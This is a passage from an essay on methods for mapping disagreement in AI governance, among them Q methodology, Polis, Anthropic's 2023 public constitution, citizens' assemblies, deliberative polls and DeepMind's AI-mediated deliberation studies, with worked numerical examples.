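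*A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) reports the best-known trial, in which twelve people from industry, government advisory bodies, universities and campaign groups compared six ways of growing oilseed rape in Britain, some with GM plants and some without. Stirling and Mayer wanted an alternative to official risk assessments, which they thought neglected many possible effects of GM crops and left out social and cultural concerns.

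The most striking result is how radically the advisers differed over which effects to include, how to describe them and how much each one mattered (*Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*). They sat on scientific committees, which usually stress what their members have in common, and a single committee opinion would have concealed these differences. Twelve interviews can't show how common each view was. A sceptic might also note that Mayer directed GeneWatch UK, a group that scrutinised genetic technologies, and ask who had picked the six options.

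The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* describes a larger project on obesity, from 2003 to 2006, in which more than 180 people in nine countries assessed 12 policies, including food labelling, taxes and limits on marketing. With that many rankings, readers need a way to tell which people think alike.

### Q methodology

William Stephenson, a British psychologist, proposed Q methodology in 1935 as a way to map many positions without averaging them. It groups people who answer a survey in similar ways, whereas ordinary statistical analysis groups questions that people answer in similar ways.

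Researchers first collect statements about an issue from interviews and articles, and choose perhaps 30 to 60 that cover the range of views. They recruit a few dozen people who are likely to hold different views on it. Each person places the statements on a grid with a fixed number of spaces at each level, from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. Because only a few statements fit at either end, people have to show which ones matter most to them. Niemeyer and Dryzek found the viewpoints on the Bloomfield Track this way.

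In a small example, three people sort nine statements about publishing model weights onto a grid with one space at +2, two at +1, three at 0, two at −1 and one at −2.

| Statement | Researcher | Firm's owner | Security head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers shouldn't depend on one supplier. | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| An equal model will soon be free to download anyway. | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Publication helps defenders more than attackers. | +1 | +1 | −2 |
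| Nobody can undo a publication. | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Hospitals install repairs too slowly. | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| The developer should decide alone. | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Data is safer on users' own machines. | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Governments should license the strongest models. | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Lost jobs matter more than break-ins. | 0 | −1 | 0 |

To compare two people, we multiply their scores on each of the nine statements, add the products and divide by 12, the sum of the squared scores in any sort. The result runs from +1 for identical sorts to −1 for opposite ones. The researcher and the firm's owner score 0.67, the researcher and the security head −0.58, and the owner and the security head −0.33.

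With a few dozen people, a computer does this for every pair and then uses factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few patterns behind many correlations. Each pattern, or factor, represents people who sorted alike. The analyst works out a typical sort for each factor and uses interviews to interpret it.

In the small example, the researcher and the owner would probably share a factor. The table also shows that all three people doubt the developer should decide alone, which would be easy to miss in an argument about hospitals and supplier lock-in.

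But in Q methodology, a factor's typical sort is a weighted average of its members' sorts. The owner puts the forecast about rivals first, while the researcher is indifferent to it. If they were in the same group, averaging their sorts would hide this difference, which the swap question revealed earlier.

### Polis

Q methodology takes each person about an hour. Polis, an open-source website, takes a few minutes, and thousands of people can use it at once. Governments in Taiwan, Finland, Britain and elsewhere have tried it. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the voting records of 119 Polis conversations, the largest with more than 33,000 participants.

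The organiser, whom Gelauff calls the convener, writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement but may add their own, in up to 140 characters. The software then groups the participants as follows:

1. It puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement.
2. It reduces the table to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the voters differ most. Each person becomes a point on a flat map, close to people who voted similarly.
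3. It clusters the points. Starting from a few centres, it assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats until little changes.
4. It compares results for different numbers of groups and reports the one that seems to fit best.

Polis can also look for statements that appeal to every group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes "group informed consensus" as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. One simple measure multiplies the groups' rates of agreement together. Suppose that 100 people fall into a group of 80 and a group of 20, and vote on two statements:

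| | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | All 100 people | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers should be free to publish any model's weights. | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.20 |
| 2. An outside body should test a model before anyone publishes it. | 80% | 75% | 79% | 0.60 |

Statement one has more support in a simple count of everyone, with 84% against 79%. Statement two scores much higher on the product because most people in both groups accept it.

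The product gives a minority some protection, but it still merges two groups' opinions into one number. It also contains a judgement about fairness, because the group of 20 has as much influence as the group of 80 and could defeat a statement by rejecting it outright. The formula gives the 20 this influence whoever they are. People may want that if the 20 are hospital staff who would suffer the break-ins, but less so if the 20 are a developer's lobbyists who arranged to vote together.

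### The 2023 public constitution

Anthropic used this kind of measure in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to let the public help write a constitution for a chatbot. A constitution here is a list of principles that developers have a model judge its own answers against during training.

About 1,000 American adults, recruited to resemble the population, used Polis to say how a chatbot should behave. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The analysis found two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements.

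The organisers then combined the statements into one text. They removed any that were hateful, irrelevant or duplicated, ranked the rest by their support across both groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them in the form that training required. About half of the content overlapped with Anthropic's own list, but the public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities. A small model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's list, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

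The procedure discarded the statements that divided the groups. Some participants wanted an AI system to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty before collective welfare, but neither statement entered the constitution. Someone who read only the final text would learn that the public wants balanced and accessible chatbots, but not that people disagree about liberty and the common good. The trained model also had no instruction for cases where the two conflict.

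Anthropic had a practical reason to merge the positions, since a model can't easily follow two contradictory principles at once. But Anthropic could have trained two models, or told one model to explain the disagreement when a user raised it. The votes showed the disagreement well enough before Anthropic merged the positions.

The exercise seems to have had little direct influence on later products. Anthropic took one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, when it trained its Claude 3 models in 2024. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. The Collective Intelligence Project later ran regular surveys about AI in many countries. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' behaviour and changed parts of its rules in response. In each case the company decided which public views to adopt.

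### Disagreement among AI experts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* posed a similar problem, because experts who disagree on many issues had to produce a single text. Bengio and colleagues describe the differing views in the text. On jobs, they write that some economists expect new work to make up for what automation removes, while others expect lower employment and wages. They also write that experts differ widely on the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. They don't recommend specific policies, so the contributors didn't have to agree on how to weigh one good against another.

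This is better than an averaged estimate because readers at least learn that the question is open. But "some experts" could mean five people or fifty. Readers also can't tell from the wording how confident each side is or which premise divides them, so a government doesn't know whether one study might settle the question.

There are reasons to write this way, since the report covers a very large number of questions and experts nominated by governments may speak more freely if nobody publishes who said what. A policy Delphi could keep that protection and still show how views are distributed. Contributors could anonymously rate the arguments on the dozen most disputed claims for importance and confidence, and an appendix could print the results.

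Anyone mapping expert opinion also has to decide whether "optimists" and "pessimists" are useful labels. In the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, 82% of the pairs that matched an optimistic conclusion about existential risk with a pessimistic one were actually in conflict, compared with 37% of such pairs about jobs. Two camps may be a fair picture of the dispute over existential risk, but they would exaggerate the division over jobs.

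### Who writes the statements?

Whoever chooses the statements people vote on has considerable influence over the result. In the conversations Gelauff studied, conveners wrote a median of 23 statements before voting began. They could also reject statements that participants submitted, and they rejected about 45% of them in the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify as having a short or a long list of statements.

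Conveners may have been removing confusing statements more than controversial ones, which would make the removals less like censorship. Some statements collected votes before they were removed, and these drew more passes than others in the same conversation, but not significantly more disagreement. This evidence doesn't cover statements that a convener rejected before anyone else saw them.

The software also favours agreeable statements. In Polis, a statement's chance of being shown normally depends partly on how many earlier voters agreed with it. Other things being equal, a statement that its first ten voters all accept gets 121 times the weight of one that they all reject. Statements that most people dislike may therefore gather few votes, even if a minority holds them strongly. Gelauff found that 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement, which may partly reflect which statements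 people were shown, and not just common ground. A bug removed this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026, so researchers could compare conversations from that period with others.

Short statements also leave out conditions. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who use the social networks Mastodon and Bluesky. Journalists had called Bluesky's users "anti-AI" after many of them blocked an AI tool. The interviewees accepted some uses of generative AI and rejected others, depending on the technology, how it was introduced and what it was for. If asked to vote on "AI belongs here", a person with such views could only agree, disagree or pass. These interviews don't show what people think about catastrophic risk, but a statement such as "developers should publish their models' weights" also leaves out conditions.

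The choice of comparison can matter as much as the choice of words. In the article cited earlier, Mayer and Stirling discuss British field trials which found that growing GM rape and beet harmed wildlife more than growing the conventional crops did, while GM maize was better for wildlife. Some scientists objected that the trials should have compared the GM plants with conventionally bred ones that tolerate the same weedkillers. Both comparisons are legitimate, and they may favour different sides. AI developers face the same choice when they pick a baseline for marginal risk. Of the four methods, multicriteria mapping handles this best, because participants choose their own criteria and can add options. But each interview takes two to three hours, so few organisers could interview thousands of people.

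### Who takes part?

Researchers using Policy Delphi and Q methodology recruit people for variety, so if eight of 30 participants share a viewpoint, they can't conclude that 27% of the public holds it. Anyone who receives the link to a Polis conversation can vote, so its percentages usually aren't poll results either, although they look more like them. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection came from Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement that asked its early supporters what it should stand for. Polis also identifies people by a browser cookie, so somebody with two devices can count as two participants.

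A proper sample solves only part of this. The 2023 exercise recruited people to match the American population but screened out those unfamiliar with generative AI, which probably made the answers better informed but less representative. It also left out everyone outside the United States, though people elsewhere use the same company's models.

Some participants hardly vote. Polis leaves anyone with fewer than seven votes out of the groups, unless they answered everything available to them or the conversation is very small. A quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and few came back. In conversations with long lists of statements, a typical participant answered only 15% of them. Most of the table of votes is then empty, and a group's apparent opinion on a statement may come from a handful of its members.

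### How many groups are there?

Polis always divides people into between two and five groups, even when they broadly agree. This makes it prone to the same problem as two-sided debates, where the method creates the sides. Three quarters of the conversations with a reported number of groups had exactly two.

The number of groups also depends partly on the order in which votes arrive. Polis recalculates the groups as votes come in, starting each time from its previous result, so two conversations with identical final votes could end with different groups. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups for 112 conversations from the final votes alone. The new number matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct, but the results make it hard to justify presenting the number of groups as a discovery about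 the public, as journalists and researchers often do.

Opinion groups aren't always an artefact of the clustering method. *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data* (2021) applied three different clustering methods to survey and simulated data and found consistent groups. This gives some reason to trust groups found in surveys where most people answer most questions, but it is weaker evidence for groups found in a mostly empty Polis table.

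The number of groups can also change which statement wins. In the earlier example with groups of 80 and 20, suppose statement three has 95% support in the larger group and 55% in the smaller, while statement four has 70% and 80%. The products are 0.52 and 0.56, so statement four wins. If the software then splits the larger group into two halves that support each statement at the same rates as before, the products become 0.50 and 0.39, and statement three wins even though no votes have changed.

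A convener can guard against this by downloading the votes when the conversation closes and repeating the analysis with two, three, four and five groups. Statement two would still rank ahead of statement one under the same split, by 0.48 to 0.20, so the convener can trust that result more than the order of statements three and four.

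## What does public deliberation add, and what does it distort?

People can vote on every statement in a Polis conversation, or answer an opinion poll, without learning anything about the subject. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which may explain part of the range. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge particular proposals. A regulator can't tell from a figure like 77% how many people would still want a slower pace after hearing a security engineer and a patient argue about it.

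In public deliberation, organisers bring members of the public together and give them evidence and time to discuss it before asking what they think.

### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about an issue and discuss it. The Bloomfield jury was a very small one. A citizens' assembly is a larger kind, often with about 100 members who meet over several weekends. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* gives an OECD count of almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion. Procedures vary, but a typical assembly works like this:

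1. Organisers send invitations to several thousand people at random. From those who accept, they draw a second lot, so that the final group matches the population in such things as age, sex, region and education.
2. An advisory group with people from different sides of the issue agrees on briefing papers and a list of speakers. Members question the speakers and may ask for others.
3. Members discuss the evidence at small tables. A facilitator at each table encourages quiet people to speak and stops talkative ones from taking over.
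4. The tables report to the whole assembly, which drafts recommendations, amends them and votes.
5. In some assemblies, members who disagree with a recommendation can write a minority report, which the organisers publish alongside it.

The second lottery, which selects members from the volunteers, corrects some kinds of bias but not others. Suppose organisers send 10,000 invitations, half of them to people who are worried about AI. If 6% of the worried people and 3% of the others accept, there will be 300 worried volunteers and 150 others. The organisers can match the population perfectly by age and region and still end up with an assembly in which two thirds of the members were already worried. To prevent this, they have to ask volunteers about their views on AI and balance the group for those too.

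Assemblies also take so much time that people with more of it, or with better knowledge of the process, can end up over-represented, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Organisers can pay members and provide childcare, which helps people who couldn't otherwise afford to come.

### Deliberative polls and assemblies

In a deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, participants fill in a questionnaire, read briefing papers, talk in small groups, question experts and then fill in the same questionnaire again. They don't try to agree or draft anything, whereas an assembly produces a common text.

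Suppose 100 people take part in a deliberative poll on whether a developer should hold back a new model for 12 weeks. The results, with invented figures, might be:

| Statement | Agree before | Agree after |
|---|---|---|
| The release should wait 12 weeks. | 50 | 60 |
| Twelve weeks of testing would catch most faults. | 40 | 65 |
| Sparing outsiders a break-in matters more than earlier medical treatments. | 55 | 55 |

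If the people who came to support delay are the same people who changed their minds about testing, the evidence probably changed their position but not their values. To check this, organisers have to match each person's two questionnaires. The totals aren't enough, because 20 people could switch each way on the last statement and the count would still be 55.

An assembly with the same 100 members might recommend that the developer release the model after 12 weeks of independent testing. The recommendation gives a reason, which a bare poll result lacks, but it doesn't mention the 40 members who disagreed. Publishing the vote count and a minority report would show how many disagreed and why.

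The deliberative poll therefore keeps disagreement more visible than an assembly does, provided that its questionnaire asks about premises as well as conclusions. Its weakness is that participants can only answer questions somebody else wrote, whereas an assembly's members can raise points the organisers never thought of. An assembly can easily combine the two formats by giving its members a questionnaire on the first and last days.

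Fishkin argues that political equality, mass participation and real deliberation are hard to achieve together. Everyone has an equal vote in an election, but many voters know little about the issues. In either format, a mini-public gives its members equal standing and time to think but leaves out almost everyone else. So 60 votes for delay after several days of discussion do not predict what the country thinks, and may not persuade the public. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay less attention to such temporary groups and more to the enduring publics that shape how people behave together.

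Online meetings can include more people. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a forum that Meta ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and others in 2022, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in small groups. Two later Meta forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants and covered questions such as how transparent chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. People can answer those questions largely from their own experience, but to judge the probability of a catastrophe, they would depend much more on what the experts told them.

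### Who picks the question and the speakers?

Critics of mini-publics object that whoever sets the question and chooses the experts can largely determine the result. A public event at Harvard in March 2026, though not a mini-public, gives some idea of how far a speaker can move an audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

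Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and afterwards. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. The people who knew least moved most:

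| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing about the arguments.)

Before the event, familiarity made no significant difference to people's estimates. Afterwards, those who had been less familiar gave higher estimates. Their confidence had also risen more, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

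Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker with no opponent would leave people more confident whether or not he was right. The study had no comparison group, Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The fall among experts is based on just two people.

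Even so, the pattern should worry organisers of mini-publics, because most people drawn by lot will be newcomers to the subject. If an hour with one speaker can move newcomers by 12 points, the choice of speakers matters a great deal. Someone could test this by having half the tables hear the sceptic first and the other half the pessimist first.

The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed, though 43% of the same people put the risk below 40%. People with quite different forecasts agreed on the priority, so organisers who asked only about priorities would have missed the difference.

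Defenders of mini-publics reply that opposing sides can share control of the briefing papers and members can call their own witnesses. Not every proposal includes these safeguards. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a representative council of 100 Americans who would choose three constitutions for AI models. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would probably vet them.

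AI companies would help write the lessons and would submit many of the candidate constitutions. Members of the public could submit their own, but only with 100,000 signatures. The council would choose from these submissions without drafting any constitutions itself. That makes its work easier, but its members could do little about a concern that all the submissions ignored.

### Pressure to agree

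People who have to produce a common text have a reason to soften what they think. A few organisers have tried handing the drafting to a language model, which at least has no opinion of its own to defend in the meeting. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine of 2024, named after Jürgen Habermas. As Tessler and colleagues, who include some of its makers, describe it, the procedure takes about 15 minutes for each question:

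1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the statements to show.
4. Members rank those statements and write criticisms of the winner.
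5. The machine drafts revised statements in the same way. Members rank those too, and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided after the exercise than before. The machine's developers repeated the result with a sample that resembled the British population.

Which statement wins depends partly on the voting rule. Suppose five people score two statements out of ten. Four give statement A nine points and the fifth gives it one, while everyone gives statement B six. A wins on total points, but B wins if the rule is to choose the statement whose lowest score is highest. An earlier version of the system tried both kinds of rule. The 2024 version uses rankings, partly because scores reward people who exaggerate. Its first statements gave minority views roughly proportionate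 weight, but the revised statements gave them more. Whether this extra weight is a fault or a useful protection is a question about values.

The system's makers accept that people can't easily see how it gets from their opinions to a statement, and that this may weaken their trust in it. Landemore adds a concern about any language model that summarises public opinion. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent, and tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than exists across the world.

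More importantly for setting out disagreements, the machine is designed to find common ground, so its final statement shows what the group could accept but not where its members still disagree. The members have already written down their opinions and criticisms, though, and an organiser could publish these beside the statement at almost no cost.

Agreement is even easier to reach when AI systems also do the arguing. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested agents that deliberate on people's behalf. Each agent interviews the person it represents, then joins the other agents in a discussion. After every round, a separate model drafts a policy.

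In 1,000 trial runs, simulated people discussed how to govern swarms, which are large groups of AI agents that act together. They produced some interesting ideas, including protection for an agent that reports another agent's misbehaviour. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the participants already agreed. They were easily satisfied with policies in ordinary language. One reason may be that people can agree to a rule such as "humans should approve high-stakes actions" without agreeing on which actions count. Anthis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings.

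They therefore gave the agents a budget to divide among four priorities. For AI and privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data. An agent that wanted more for one priority now had to take it from another, and the agents began to disagree again.

To see how much of their own way people got, the study compared each person's preferred budget with the group's final one:

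similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points)

If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities and each priority got 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. These add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Setting a budget helps prevent vague agreement, and human assemblies could do it too. But it also requires participants to express every value as an amount of money. The civil-liberties lawyer in the earlier example could give 100% of the money to limits on surveillance, but she couldn't say that those limits should never be traded for something else. The final budget also merges everyone's positions into one.

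Real people don't always agree as readily as simulated people, who have no experience or interests of their own to make them hold out. The Bloomfield jury, for example, stayed split to the end. Secret ballots and minority reports make such splits safer to admit.

### Unequal voices

In almost any meeting, some people speak more than others, and listeners take some speakers more seriously. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that deliberation can therefore favour those who already have status, and Young's complaint about formal argument supports the same conclusion. Choosing participants by lottery doesn't ensure that they are heard equally. Facilitators can share out speaking time, but they can't make participants give a cleaner's forecast the same weight as a surgeon's.

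DeepMind's agents removed several of these inequalities. They communicated only in text, used aliases, and each sent one message per round. Anthis and colleagues then ran 5,947 simulated deliberations over budgets to find out what still affected influence, varying six things at random:

| What varied | Effect on the person's influence |
|---|---|
| Length of messages, from about 5 to 100 words | Longer messages brought more |
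| Cooperativeness | Less cooperative agents had more |
| Stating preferences as numbers | Brought more, though exaggerated numbers helped less than honest ones |
| Speaking order | Later speakers had more |
| Underlying model | Claude Opus 5 had the most and Mistral Large the least, of five |
| Structured argument or personal stories | No significant difference |

Some old inequalities came back in a new form. In a real process, people who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a better model, would have an advantage. Organisers could partly fix this by giving everyone the same model, limiting message length and rotating the speaking order.

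The result for personal stories doesn't settle Young's complaint, because AI agents listened to the stories and an AI model wrote the policy. It is weak evidence of how a committee of lawyers would respond to a story.

The study also had 746 American adults try three ways of dividing a budget: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to represent them, and giving their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. People rated the first two about equally fair.

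Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part in person, based on a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. The same calculation gives about 58% for the direct comparison at the end and 40% for ratings during the discussions, so the size of the benefit depends on the measure used.

None of the participants deliberated with other humans. When asked to imagine doing so, they split evenly over whether they would rather take part themselves or send an agent. Taking part themselves changed people's budgets slightly more than sending an agent did, by 15.4 points compared with 13.9. A person who sends an agent isn't there to hear an argument and reconsider, which is much of the reason for deliberating.

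People with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves, and one participant with a placating agent felt "steamrolled". This gives each person an incentive to use a pushier agent, but if everyone does, nobody gains an advantage and the discussion gets worse. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about people manipulating such a system.

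Anthis and colleagues want agents to add to human participation without replacing it. They suggest that agents could discuss material that is confidential or that ordinary participants would need long training to follow, although the experiment didn't test this. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels go further in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, criticising simulations that substitute for real participation. Their criticism applies most clearly to the simulated people in the influence experiment. An agent that has interviewed a real person at least starts from something that person said, and participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately.

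### What sponsors do with the results

A sponsor can pay for a deliberation, praise it and ignore it. In 2023 Landemore advised an OpenAI programme that chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to design ways of gathering public input. She writes that the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but it did not involve the public in writing its January 2026 constitution.

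Governments have sometimes acted on the work of citizens' assemblies. Ireland held a referendum after its assembly considered abortion, and in 2018 voters changed the constitution. In France, 150 citizens met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals on climate policy. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of governing AI through such assemblies, claims that more than 60% of the proposals are now in policy. That figure comes from an advocate and depends on how one counts proposals the government adopted in a weaker form.

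Sponsors have one good reply to this objection. A parliament that had to obey an assembly of 150 people drawn by lot would be less accountable than one that could refuse, because voters can't elect or remove the assembly's members. A sponsor could instead promise beforehand to give public reasons for accepting or rejecting each recommendation. If a government then rejected a 12-week delay, readers could see whether it doubts that testing would catch the faults or cares more about early access.

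Frazier's council would have more leverage, because companies that ignored its choices would lose government business. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests two other definite roles for assemblies. One assembly could meet before any emergency to set limits on what officials may do in one, since there may be little time to deliberate once it begins. Another could review an incident and judge whether institutions had acted legitimately. Citizens can do both without knowing how to trace a break-in through server logs, because both tasks concern what people are willing to accept.

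Ignoring an assembly may also do harm in countries where trust is already low. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, writes that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, while confidence in the federal government and technology executives has fallen sharply. He expects public input to ease that distrust, but it might deepen it if people spend several weekends on recommendations and never get an answer.

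### Letting a global assembly set the pace

No single country's assembly can settle how fast frontier AI should advance, because people everywhere would live with the result. According to Democracy Without Borders, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that an assembly drawn from around the world could join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) makes a broader case for using randomly chosen citizens to govern AI.

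Landemore's most ambitious version appeared in September 2026 in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang. Landemore and Tang argue that AI companies and governments are in a *stag hunt*. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for the hare only if he doubts the others. Similarly, they say, each company and government would do best in a shared slowdown but races because it expects its rivals to race.

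Invented numbers show how little doubt this takes. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth nothing. If q is the probability that all its rivals keep to the slowdown, the company should slow down when

10 × q > 6

or when q is above 60%. With five rivals, each 90% likely to keep to it independently of the others, q is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The company races, even though everyone prefers the slowdown and nearly everyone can be trusted. If each rival is 95% reliable, q rises to 77% and the company slows down.

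On this account, the obstacle is an expectation about what rivals will do, which better information can change. Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Independent evaluators with access to companies' systems could do some of the verification. But if the companies hire the evaluators and also define the risk thresholds, a rival government has little reason to be reassured. Landemore and Tang therefore look to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

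The argument fails for anyone who values winning more than a shared slowdown. If racing ahead while the others wait is worth 12 instead of 6, a company will race even if it is certain its rivals will keep their word, and no witness can change that. According to Hendrix, President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he meant it literally, his government is not in a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang would answer that a race might ruin the winner too, but he may not accept that claim about risk.

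An assembly may also struggle to win everyone's trust as a witness. If it had 150 members in proportion to the world's population, about 26 would come from China and six from the United States. An American government might not accept the assembly's verdict and might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. The members would also depend on evaluators to tell them what was happening inside the companies. They would be better placed to judge how much delay people would accept for a given gain in safety, which is a question about values.

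Landemore had offered a faster plan in August. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and, within months, draft a short statement of what the world wants from AI. People would then revise it in online discussions, and national and local assemblies would feed into a final global assembly, which could replace the earlier text. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts cannot enforce, though governments damage their reputations by violating it. She also wants the first consultation to report results by region. These might show that people in Western countries stress individual privacy, while people in India and many African countries care more about development and control over their own data.

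A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to add community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was first held in Geneva in July 2026. Finlay (2026) explains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that a UN scientific panel of 40 researchers is meant to assemble evidence, which the Dialogue then turns into direction for policymakers. The campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. Patel and Wilson (2025) write in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the assembly would start with climate change. At the end of July, the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

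The campaign's interim secretariat, Connected by Data, had compared several designs two years earlier in its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024). One is a global assembly, chosen by lot and run alongside community assemblies, that writes consensus reports. Another is a "deliberative review", in which regional panels meet before a summit or a scientific report and send delegates with the public's views. The regional panels seem better suited to setting out a disagreement. If a panel in Nairobi wants open model weights and one in Berlin wants them restricted, each can send its own reasons to the UN, whereas a consensus report would need wording that both sides could accept.

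## What happens when the dispute turns out to be factual?

Sending the UN each panel's separate reasons works well as long as the Nairobi and Berlin panels disagree because they care about different things. But Nairobi may expect publishing a model's weights to help defenders more than attackers, while Berlin expects the opposite. At least one panel is then mistaken, and a government can't work out which one from a document that presents both views with equal care.

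### How value-centred methods go wrong

Methods designed for differences in values tend to treat everything people say as part of an outlook. In the Q sort described earlier, participants place "Hospitals install repairs too slowly" on the same grid as "Researchers shouldn't depend on one supplier". Maintenance records could settle most of the claim about hospitals, once everyone agrees how slow is too slow. But if the analyst calls the resulting factor "the security-minded perspective", the claim starts to look like part of someone's character, and nobody asks for the records.

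A claim can also stay in the debate after it has been refuted. Suppose the group that wants to publish says that an equally capable model is already free to download, and testers then find that the best downloadable model fails most of the same tasks. The claim still takes up the same space on an argument map, and Polis users can keep voting for it. A facilitator who wants to seem neutral may hesitate to intervene. It would be fairer to print the test result next to the claim and ask everyone who relied on it whether they still want to publish.

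Compromise is harmful when the parties bargain over a probability. A developer who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a regulator who puts it at 2% might settle on 1%. Splitting the difference over a release date gives each side some of what it wants, but agreeing on a probability doesn't change how dangerous the model is. Parties who expect to bargain also have a reason to start with estimates they don't believe.

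Averaging forecasts can be reasonable, because the errors in honest, independent estimates partly cancel. But the result can depend heavily on the kind of average. In the best-known attempt to resolve a factual dispute about AI risk, one group ended with a median estimate of 0.12% and the other with 20%. The ordinary average of the two is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%.

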